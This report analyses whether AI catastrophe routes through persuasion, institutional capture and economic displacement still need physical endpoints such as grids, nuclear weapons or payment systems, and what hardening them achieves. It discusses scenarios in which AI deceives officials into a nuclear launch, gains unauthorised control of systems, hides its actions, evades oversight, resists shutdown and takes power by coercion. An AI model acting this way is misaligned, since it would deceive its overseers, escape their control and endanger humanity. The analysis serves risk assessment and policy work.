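# Do non-physical AI harm routes still end in physical endpoints, and what does that mean for hardening them?

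## The question and the terms it needs

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how AI systems, or people using them, could cause mass death, the collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Accounts of such a catastrophe differ in what does the damage. In one, an AI system runs a cyberattack that blacks out a national power grid, breaking something its owners wanted to keep running. In another, an AI adviser persuades a government to give a ruinous order, such as a missile launch on a false warning. Authorised officers then launch missiles that work as their builders intended, without the AI breaking anything.

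*AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) describes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid as the first documented attack on critical control systems to cause a large-scale blackout. According to *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the research organisation GovAI, a catastrophic attack that did $100 billion of damage in the United States would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. GovAI concluded that attackers are held back by the difficulty of coordinating many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, and found no single technical bottleneck.

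The adviser, by contrast, must convince only a few people, perhaps just one. The worry that a computer could mislead people into a disastrous decision is much older than today's AI systems. The World Economic Forum (2018) illustrated it with a scene from 1983, in which a siren went off in a bunker and a screen showed one man the word "launch". It then discussed a paper from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, on how computers might "lead humans into making devastating decisions" about nuclear weapons.

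Governments and companies can spend money on protecting grids, weapons and payment systems, but it is much less clear how well this guards against catastrophes that might begin with persuasion, the capture of institutions or the loss of human work. If these catastrophes still depend on a grid or a weapon in the end, protecting it blocks many routes to harm at once; otherwise, the same spending leaves part of the danger untouched.

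### Routes, endpoints and hardening

A *route* is a chain of causes that runs from an AI system's behaviour or use to a catastrophic outcome. A route is *non-physical* when its early stages work through beliefs, institutions or markets, regardless of how it ends.

*Persuasion* changes what people believe or want, so that they do the harm themselves or let it happen. During a pandemic, for example, millions might refuse a vaccine because the chatbots they trust have told them it is poison. *Institutional capture* lets an AI system, or a small group that controls one, make the decisions of a government, an army or a company while its offices and procedures stay in place. Ministers might still sign the decrees, for example, but an AI system writes them and nobody left in the ministry can judge them. *Economic displacement* removes the income and bargaining power that people get from their work.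 Firms could replace most of their staff with AI, for example, and households would lose the wages that paid for their food and housing.

One of these routes can lead to another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how people who lose economic leverage also lose political influence, while the owners of AI systems gain it, so displacement may turn into capture without anyone planning it.

An *endpoint* is an asset, such as a weapon, a power grid or a payment system, whose use or failure does the final damage. A grid is the endpoint when its failure stops the pumps that supply a city with water. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) instead uses "endpoints" to mean extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. This report calls those final states *outcomes*, and uses *endpoint* for the asset that brings them about.

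*Hardening* means making an endpoint harder to seize, misuse or break, or quicker to restore. A utility can harden its grid by disconnecting its control computers from the internet or by keeping spare transformers.

It matters whether the person doing the harm is entitled to operate the endpoint. In an *outsider attack*, someone with no right to operate an endpoint uses or damages it. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that in October 2026 hackers manipulated the refrigeration controls of French supermarkets, that some units rose above 50°C and that the retailers had to throw food away. In *authorised misuse*, people who are entitled to operate the endpoint use it in a way that causes harm. They may have been deceived or persuaded, or they may control the institution that owns it. The officers do this when they launch missiles on an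 AI adviser's false warning.

The line between an outsider and an authorised user can be fine. A thief who shuts down a substation with a stolen password is an outsider, but an engineer who shuts it down because a convincing caller told her to is an authorised user. Locks, passwords and network barriers are meant to keep out people without permission, so they do not stop the engineer. Other measures, such as a rule that two people must approve an action, restrict authorised users as well. Calling an endpoint "well protected" therefore means little without specifying whether it is protected against outsiders, authorised users or both.

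### Why finance counts as an endpoint

Finance may seem out of place on a list with weapons and power stations, because they are physical objects and money is mostly records and promises. A bank balance is an entry in a database, and a payment changes two such entries.

However, a limited number of banks, card networks and clearing houses (firms that settle what banks owe one another) keep the records that nearly everyone else relies on, and their computers can stop working. Online banking services in the United States had outages in November 2026. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributed the banks' outages to a rapid succession of security patches for software flaws that AI tools had discovered, not to an AI attack. Officials also treat finance as a target. After Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find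 and exploit software flaws, the heads of banks held an urgent meeting with the US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve on April 7, 2026, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also names finance, along with energy, food and healthcare, in a warning reported by Eastern Eye.

Physical supply, in turn, depends on those records. A wholesaler sends food to a shop because it expects the shop to pay. The haulier buys diesel with a card, and the mill pays the farmer by transfer. If the records cannot be updated, sellers cannot tell whether they will be paid, so they have a reason to hold on to their goods. Shelves then empty even though the lorries and ovens still work.

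It is uncertain how long a stoppage would have to last before this happened. Cash, credit between firms that know each other and government orders to keep delivering could bridge a gap. Sienicki and Sienicki list finance with electricity and water as services that sustain modern civilisation, and say that financial instability may restrict production, but they give no example. Cato Institute calls the November outages life-disrupting, which is much less severe than a halt in the food supply. The case for counting finance therefore rests more on the mechanism than on any recorded collapse.

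Finance also depends on another physical endpoint, the power grid. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* notes that finance, telecommunications, healthcare and transport all rely heavily on electricity, which in the continental United States comes from more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids. Even a payment network with flawless software will stop in a long blackout once its backup power runs out, so protecting the grid is part of protecting finance.

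Only the technical system counts as the endpoint, not economic life in general. A market crash or a wave of dismissals can also cut production, but the payment computers keep running normally, so making them more secure would not help. By the same test, a parliament is not an endpoint, although many people depend on it, because its decisions do damage only when soldiers, officials or machines carry them out. Public opinion is not an endpoint either, because it has no control system to defend.

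### Two readings of "every route ends physically"

People sometimes argue that every route to an AI catastrophe must end in something physical, so defenders should concentrate on physical things. The premise has two readings, and the conclusion follows from only one.

The *trivial reading* of the premise is that deaths are physical events. People die of blast, infection, cold or hunger, not of an argument alone. This is true of any catastrophe that kills, including those that no guard or engineer could have stopped at the last step. The *substantive reading* is that routes to catastrophe pass through a short list of assets that defenders can protect.

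One example shows how much the two readings differ. Suppose that AI systems take over most paid work in a region, wages disappear, farms and shippers sell only to those who can still pay, and people starve. The trivial reading still holds because starvation is physical, but the substantive reading fails because every warehouse, grid and payment system worked, and guarding the warehouses better would not have fed anyone. This report uses *supply failure* to mean harm in which food, power, income or care no longer reaches people although nobody has attacked anything.

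Only the substantive reading bears on hardening, because hardening has to be applied to something in particular. The trivial reading makes the substantive one seem more plausible than it should, often through the remark that AI has no body and so must take control of something that does. Sienicki and Sienicki reply that a body is one channel of influence among several, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. An AI system that works through a human operator certainly has physical effects, but the machine in front of the operator is not necessarily the best place to stop them.

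*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, gives four example classes of catastrophe that could form the short list: interference with transport systems, compromise of power generation and grids, the design and release of new pathogens, and unauthorised control of advanced weapons, including nuclear arsenals. Pathogens fit less neatly than grids, because defenders would have to guard the laboratories and supplies needed to make them. The four classes are not exhaustive, and the United States alone recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In remarks that Axios published, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, said he expected an attack by AI agents that had escaped their users' control to hit one of the less protected sectors, such as water or food.

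The substantive reading therefore depends on three claims, each of which can fail separately. The first is that the route needs an endpoint, which is not true of supply failure. The second is that endpoints are few, which matters because hardening one can lead to *substitution*, a shift to another means of harm. The third is that protection works against whoever would do the harm, which is doubtful in cases of authorised misuse.

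### Three positions

One position is that non-physical routes are only *upstream causes*. Persuasion or capture may bring an AI system within reach of an endpoint, but without the endpoint there is no catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, comes closest to this view in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and concluded that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the key physical systems, could persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and could carry on without human support. Persuasion is one of these conditions, but in a supporting role. Vermeer's remedies therefore include fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse chemicals and better pandemic surveillance. His team set aside lesser disasters, including the collapse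 of society, so its conclusion applies only to extinction.

Others hold that non-physical routes are *complete alternatives* that can lead to catastrophe without any attack on an endpoint. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI systems which gradually replace people in the economy, culture and the state could leave humanity permanently without influence, even if no AI system makes a coordinated bid for power. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, reverses the team's order of events and argues that once humans have lost control, killing a population takes no special technology, as historical genocides have shown. If that is right, control over people is the decisive step, and guarding any particular weapon comes too late to help much.

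On the remaining view, non-physical routes remove the defences that would otherwise contain a physical disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The trigger may be modest, because by then society has lost its *response capacity*, which is its ability to notice a threat, agree on action and recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes one way this could happen, in which persuasive AI systems come to determine most of what people believe and so reduce humanity's ability even to discuss the dangers of AI. A physical endpoint may still do the final damage, but the earlier losses determine whether that damage stays local or becomes a catastrophe.

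The answer need not be the same for every route. Persuasion might matter mainly as a way to reach weapons, while displacement might need no weapon at all. The same route might also need an endpoint to cause extinction but not to cause disempowerment. Deciding whether to harden a given endpoint therefore means judging how much of the danger from a given route this would remove, and whether the same money would do more good elsewhere, for instance on response capacity or on limits to what authorised users can do.

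The first step in reaching that judgement is to specify the outcome, because an attacker needs different things to leave people fed but powerless than to leave no one alive. The second is to trace persuasion, economic displacement and institutional capture separately, link by link, and ask whether each would still cause the harm if the physical endpoint were out of reach. Where an endpoint is necessary, the third step is to check how well its protection works against attackers who switch to other targets and against users who already have authorised access. The value of hardening can be estimated only after these steps, because it depends on all their results.

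## Deciding which outcomes count as catastrophe

The $100 billion blackout that GovAI describes would be a hundred times California law's threshold for a catastrophe, if all its damage counted as loss of property. It would be only a hundredth of the $10 trillion threshold in a well-known academic definition, and it would come nowhere near causing human extinction. Whether a harm route needs a physical endpoint depends just as much on which outcome is being considered.

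Writers on AI risk often don't say which outcomes they count as catastrophes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both critics and proponents use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. One of their examples is an article by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which he appears to use all three as synonyms.

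### Thresholds of death and damage

The simplest definitions count losses. Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) collects essays on dangers ranging from nuclear war to totalitarianism and social collapse. According to Baum's (2009) review, its threshold for a global catastrophe is roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. An event that kills 10 million people therefore qualifies even if the world recovers fully within a generation.

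*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses a different threshold, calling a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people, but still allows eventual recovery. Affecting people is a much weaker condition than killing them. The paper's examples include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies and democratic institutions that fail under AI-powered disinformation. Neither has to cause 10 million deaths, so economic displacement can count as catastrophic under one definition and not the other, even before anyone has examined how it does harm.

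Neither definition mentions an endpoint. An event that killed 10 million people within days would usually involve one, such as a nuclear weapon, but a supply failure that starved the same number over several years would not. The money threshold is even easier to reach without an endpoint, because a market crash alone could erase $10 trillion, though whether such a loss counts as "damage" is debatable.

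### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Other definitions are based on what remains possible afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they make inescapable: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives "with little or no value". Sienicki and Sienicki's three outcomes replace dystopia with permanent disempowerment, which could be pleasant to live under.

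In the strict sense, *extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. People live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so an account of extinction has to include what would kill the last of them. The definition doesn't require a physical endpoint, since humans would also die out if they stopped having children. In practice, though, extinction seems to require a physical means of killing people worldwide, as Vermeer's team at RAND concluded. The case for guarding physical endpoints therefore looks strongest for this outcome.

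*Irreversible collapse* leaves people alive but permanently unable to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold for it, and they separate how long a collapse lasts from whether people can undo it. A collapse lasting centuries may still end in recovery. Two disasters with similar losses can also lead to very different futures if only one leaves the knowledge and organisation needed to rebuild. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an argument that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

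In practice, a sudden collapse would require physical endpoints such as grids or payment systems to fail in many countries at about the same time. Hardening could prevent or shorten those failures. Whether the collapse became permanent would depend more on how well the survivors could respond, and a grid operator has limited influence over that. A slow decay of institutions and skills might lead to the same state without involving any endpoint.

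*Permanent disempowerment* is the only one of these outcomes that can be complete without physical damage or deaths. Humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has no realistic way of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could happen as people delegate important decisions to AI systems that seem more capable or reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change the rules, until people's remaining formal authority has no effect. The outcome requires only that people lose influence relative to AI systems, though it matters whether they also lose the means to support themselves.

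Weapons may still matter. A government may be impossible to remove because it has an army, even if the army never has to fire. In that case, a physical endpoint helps sustain the outcome, although no one uses it to do damage in the ordinary sense.

### Why the outcomes need separate evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki use a simple piece of probability to keep sudden and gradual routes apart. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and let E be any of the three permanent outcomes. Then:

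P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes once the catastrophe has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that C has a 10% chance and Q is 80%. The first term is then 10% × 20%, or 2%. The second term covers permanent outcomes that arrive without the catastrophe, as gradual disempowerment might. Anyone who leaves this term out assumes that such outcomes have zero probability. People who argue that every route must pass through a physical disaster make this assumption, usually without defending it.

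The formula also shows why evidence for severe disruption is not evidence for a permanent outcome. If researchers showed that AI agents could black out a continent, we would learn something about P(C) but little about Q, which depends on whether people could restore power, food and government afterwards. The same applies to warnings about disempowerment. If a survey found that ministries use AI to draft most of their decisions, we would know that they delegate this work, but not whether ministers could take it back.

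### Whether powerlessness without suffering is a catastrophe

Some people would not count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe. Suppose AI systems run the economy and the state, everyone is healthier and safer than today, and nobody can change the arrangement. Most individuals already have almost no influence over civilisation's long-term direction, and few regard this as a disaster. On this view, "catastrophe" should be reserved for mass death and suffering.

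Swoboda and colleagues narrow the term for a different reason. The current debate is mostly about extinction, so they propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction. This proposal is only about how to use the term and gives no reason to think disempowerment is harmless. But adopting it would exclude disempowerment, the outcome for which physical endpoints matter least, and so make hardening those endpoints look like more complete protection than it is.

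The usual reply appeals to lost potential. A prisoner serving a life sentence in a comfortable cell may suffer little, but he has lost most of what he could have done. Humanity could similarly lose the chance to correct its mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that AI could lock in present values and curtail moral progress. If people in 1700 had permanently handed their affairs to a machine that acted on the values of their time, slavery might still be legal.

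This reply works only if the lost futures were much better than the one people get. If the AI systems governed well and kept improving, little of value might be missing, and Ord's phrase "little or no value" would not fit. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would still object. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the classification involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses a separate term, "ikigai risks", from the Japanese word for a purpose in life, for futures in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose. Counting comfortable disempowerment as a catastrophe therefore requires a premise about value as well as a prediction. A reader who rejects that premise can drop this outcome, which considerably weakens the case for routes without physical endpoints.

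A second objection is that people who are alive, fed and numerous can still vote, strike or switch the machines off. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition already allows for this, because dependence and temporary delegation do not count as permanent disempowerment. The disagreement is about when disempowerment becomes permanent, which may be hard to see at the time. For example, a minister may keep the legal power to switch off the system that runs a benefits office. If nobody is left who can run the office without it, switching it off would stop the payments, so she is unlikely to do it.

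In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. The choice matters for the second objection. Suppose people still have a 1% chance of regaining their influence. They have arguably kept their potential, because a good future remains possible, but the future has lost nearly all of its expected value. Sienicki and Sienicki are closer to the first approach, since they hold that a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a loss irreversible. Expected value seems more useful for decisions about prevention, because by the time anyone could prove that the loss was permanent, it would be too late to prevent it.

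### How laws and company rules settle the question

Legislators and companies have to choose a definition before they can require anyone to assess catastrophic risk, and the choice decides which routes they cover. California enacted SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

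- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The drafters chose the number of victims, and an earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

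The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a compromise between the governor and the bill's sponsor replaced much of the original text with language similar to California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

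Both laws cover persuasion only in part. An AI system that defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one incident, without human oversight, could qualify, because the definition includes theft by false pretence. A chatbot that talked millions of people out of a vaccine would not obviously fit any of the three behaviours. Almost no economic displacement would count, because it is not a single incident and neither state treats lost share value as property damage. Both laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, so a ruinous but lawful order from a captured administration would not count. Permanent disempowerment without deaths, injuries or property damage cannot meet the definition. That doesn't show that legislators thought it harmless, because the laws impose duties on developers, and a single incident is much easier to trace to one developer's model than a gradual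 change in society.

The European Union's Code of Practice takes in more. It is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets no minimum number of deaths, and it names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
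- harmful manipulation

The last of these means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This definition covers both the chatbot and the adviser who persuades a government to launch missiles, and it does not require physical damage.

Developers who follow the Code must always assess these four risks and look for others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code suggests risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power, as examples. Assessments can therefore include displacement and capture, but these aren't always required, as manipulation is. The Code also treats a risk as more systemic if its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, so it is closer to Bostrom's definition than the American laws are.

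AI companies have disagreed about whether to include persuasion in their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they track in their models. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation the same year and still described it as "exploratory" in March 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. That wording fits a deliberate campaign better than a gradual growth of dependence without misuse.

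Under OpenAI's decision, its framework no longer tracks a model's persuasive ability separately. This does not show that OpenAI considers persuasion safe, because a company can also restrict what its users do. Both companies write their own frameworks and can revise them whenever they choose, so neither position settles whether persuasion can lead to catastrophe.

The table below compares the outcomes with the three routes. The second column shows the answer so far, and the remaining columns show the question that decides each case.

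| Outcome | Does it require an endpoint? | Persuasion | Economic displacement | Institutional capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage | Not by definition; usually in practice for sudden mass death | Could changed beliefs kill this many people without a weapon? | Could lost income cause hunger on this scale? | Could lawful orders or neglect kill this many people? |
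| Extinction | Not by definition; probably in practice | Could persuaded people supply a means of killing everyone? | Could lost income kill people who live outside the market economy? | Would a captured state have a means of killing everyone? |
| Irreversible collapse | Not by definition; in practice if the collapse is sudden | Could false beliefs stop survivors from rebuilding? | Could essential skills disappear for good? | Could captured institutions block recovery for good? |
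| Permanent disempowerment | No, though unused weapons may help to sustain it | Could people permanently lose the ability to judge for themselves? | Could people permanently lose their bargaining power? | Could those in control close every way back? |

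## Tracing a route and testing whether the endpoint is needed

Whether an endpoint matters depends on the steps between the start and the end, so the route has to be written out as a chain. People often leave those steps out, saying only that AI systems spread disinformation and civilisation collapses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides the chain into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In its model of a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. In the event, this AI creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Most safeguards in the model, such as halting development when AI systems approach dangerous levels of automated research, come before the event.

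Three boxes are too few for judging an endpoint, because the middle one can cover very different events. The AI might break into an automated laboratory and run it alone, or it might place orders with ordinary firms whose staff don't know what they are helping to make. Better network security could stop the break-in but not the orders. The event therefore needs to be split until each link is one actor doing one thing.

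A route is easier to trace backwards from the outcome. If we start from the deaths, each earlier link has only a few candidates, whereas persuasion could lead people to refuse a vaccine, vote differently or do nothing. In the case of the AI adviser whose false warning leads a government to launch its missiles, people starve because harvests fail, and harvests fail because smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. The cities burn because of the missiles, which are the endpoint. Officers launched them on the order of their leader, who gave it because he believed the adviser.

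Four questions about these last links show what protecting the endpoint could achieve:

1. Would the outcome still follow if the endpoint were unavailable?
2. Who operates the endpoint at the end, an outsider or its lawful controller?
3. How many other means would do?
4. Is the harm an attack or a supply failure?

"Unavailable" here means that nobody can use the endpoint to do harm. A missile is unavailable if nobody can fire it, and a power grid is unavailable if nobody can bring it down, so it keeps delivering electricity. The test leaves the rest of the chain unchanged and allows no replacement for the endpoint. If the leader cannot fire his missiles, the chain stops at a mistaken belief. If people starve because they have lost their wages, there is nothing to make unavailable, and they still starve.

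The answer to the second question shows whether protection has to keep outsiders out or restrict authorised users. For the missiles, it has to restrict authorised users, and requiring a second, independent source to confirm any warning might help.

Only the third question considers replacements. Even if a chain would break without a particular endpoint, protecting that endpoint may achieve little, because the actor could use something else. A replacement should count only if the same actor could realistically obtain it. For example, if a terrorist group cannot get into a grid's control room, a nuclear arsenal does not count as a replacement, because the group could not realistically get one.

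The answer to the last question depends on how the harm began, regardless of what people eventually die of, because a defender has something to intercept only if there was an attack.

### Checking the chain for missing links

A chain can look complete and still lack a step. "Hackers black out a city, and civilisation collapses" has an endpoint and an outcome but no account of how one city's trouble reached everyone else. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a paper first published in 2018, provide a way to find such gaps. They divide a global catastrophe into three parts:

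- a *critical system* that the threat pushes past its safe limits
- a *spread mechanism* that carries the failure around the world
- a *failure of prevention or mitigation* that lets both happen

In their example, an asteroid strikes because nobody has the technology to deflect it. Dust then spreads around the world and blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the food system. A regional crop failure would fall far short of a global catastrophe because nothing would spread it to other regions.

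In the missile example, the critical system is food, the spread mechanism is smoke in the atmosphere, and the failure of prevention is that nobody checked the warning. The endpoint and the critical system therefore differ, and defenders can protect either. Avin and colleagues point out that asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all cut off sunlight, so ways of producing food without it would help against all three. Such food would help no matter who launched the missiles or why, which is not true of any lock on a missile. They add that a measure is not a priority just because it helps against several risks, since probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

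Non-physical stages also fit this classification. It includes ideologies and viral videos among the things that spread by encouraging people to pass them on, so persuasion can spread a failure around the world as well as start one. Capture fits under failed prevention. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

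The check is weaker for disempowerment. The classification defines a critical system as one whose disturbance could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Humanity might still count as surviving in that form if people were healthy and numerous but powerless. The classification therefore helps with routes to mass death and collapse, but a route to disempowerment could be complete without any entry under "critical system".

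### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer's team at RAND worked back from the most demanding outcome, human extinction. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American, the team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI that tried to cause extinction could succeed, not how likely extinction was or whether an AI would want it.

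Nuclear weapons did not refute the hypothesis. Even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus warheads in the world, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and even detonating them where there is the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The report also considered how AI might bring about a nuclear launch. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists its three possibilities:

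- a government deliberately gives AI a part in its decisions about nuclear weapons
- AI deceives officials, either with messages about an adversary's intentions or with false technical data
- AI gains unauthorised control through computer systems

Only the last of the three is an attack by outsiders, so keeping intruders out of the launch system would address only that one. In the other two, the weapon's lawful controllers fire it or have chosen to let a machine influence the decision. In its reply to the report, the Existential Risk Observatory noted that the team considered deception and unauthorised control serious risks, and did not call them existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. With a threshold of 10 million deaths, the same analysis would have clearly supported protecting nuclear weapons.

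Pathogens came closer to refuting the hypothesis. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team nevertheless judged that engineered pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would need human helpers or capable robots to find and kill them. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintain its power supply had died. According to passages quoted in The Sociable, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

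The strongest counterexample was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, even if people had to move to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report called this a true extinction threat, although it was unclear how AI would help to cause it. The endpoint here is chemical manufacturing. The plants could run normally, without any breakdown or intrusion, and their employees might not know what the total output was for.

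Each of these methods depends on a physical asset, so for extinction the answer to the first question is mostly yes. Testing assets one at a time can still mislead. The team noted that a capable adversary might combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons, which are not enough for extinction on their own, against the survivors of a pandemic.

The team's four requirements for extinction include controlling key physical systems and persuading people. An AI would need all four, so denying it any one would prevent extinction. The requirements therefore support hardening less than they first seem to, because physical control is only one of the four. Keeping AI systems dependent on human maintenance would work just as well, if anyone could guarantee it.

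The requirements also overlap. An AI that can persuade people to help it may not need to break into a chemical plant, because the staff can run the plant for it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the four requirements. Its chance of meeting all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If any AI persuasive enough to meet the requirement about people also gains physical control through them, only three independent requirements remain, and the probability doubles to 12.5%. Securing the plant against hackers would not lower this figure, but limiting what the staff can do might.

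It is still unclear how many other methods exist. The Observatory objected that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have covered every case, but it would be stronger if the Observatory had described a specific fourth method. In a later exercise, RAND itself imagined an AI that controlled robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. That scenario gives defenders more assets to consider, but it does not show that water and power failures could kill everyone.

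### Whether control comes before killing

The Observatory's main objection was that control comes before killing. Those who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want, but show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered after about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants.

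The example shows that control can require very little killing, but not that it requires no force, because the surrender followed a bombing. The ratio also understates the force involved, because the 1,150 deaths exclude everyone killed in the fighting elsewhere since German troops had invaded four days earlier. The Dutch were also responding to the threat that the same aircraft could bomb another city the next day.

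The first of the four questions makes this clearer. Without the bombers, the Dutch might have held out longer, but the German army was still advancing and could have forced a surrender later. Without the bombers or the army, the Dutch would not have surrendered. The surrender therefore required some means of physical coercion, but not bombers in particular. An AI that took power in the same way would also need weapons or people willing to use them.

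Even so, the Observatory's argument implies limits on what hardening can do. If an AI needs only enough force to frighten a population, it can use many more kinds of weapons than if it must kill everyone, so protecting any one of them achieves less. Guarding a weapon can keep an AI from gaining the power to coerce, but only before a takeover, because afterwards the AI commands the people who control and guard the weapon. Outside armies freed the Netherlands after five years of occupation, but humanity as a whole would have nobody outside to rescue it.

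Part of the Observatory's account involves no bombers. An AI might shape what people see in the media until they no longer wanted to resist. It might also steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people. In the theft route, a bank's computers are an early link rather than the endpoint, because they do none of the final damage. Securing them could still leave the AI unable to pay anyone. Working back from the outcome should therefore continue past the endpoint, in case an earlier link also depends on something defenders can protect.

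The Observatory concedes that all this is speculative. Rotterdam is not evidence that AI could take over by persuasion alone. That depends on how persuasive AI systems are and what persuaded people can be led to do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The owner of a grid or a bank can directly block only one of these, access to real-world systems.

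### Whether Kasirzadeh's blackout is essential

Kasirzadeh developed her accumulative hypothesis as an alternative to what she calls the "decisive" view, in which a single superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe. In a well-known example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible eliminates humanity to get more resources and avoid being switched off.

Her main illustration of the accumulative hypothesis is MISTER, a scenario set in 2040 whose name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, fabricated images and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. The world economy has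 split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

So far, nearly everything has happened through beliefs, institutions and markets. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments preoccupied with crises at home cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

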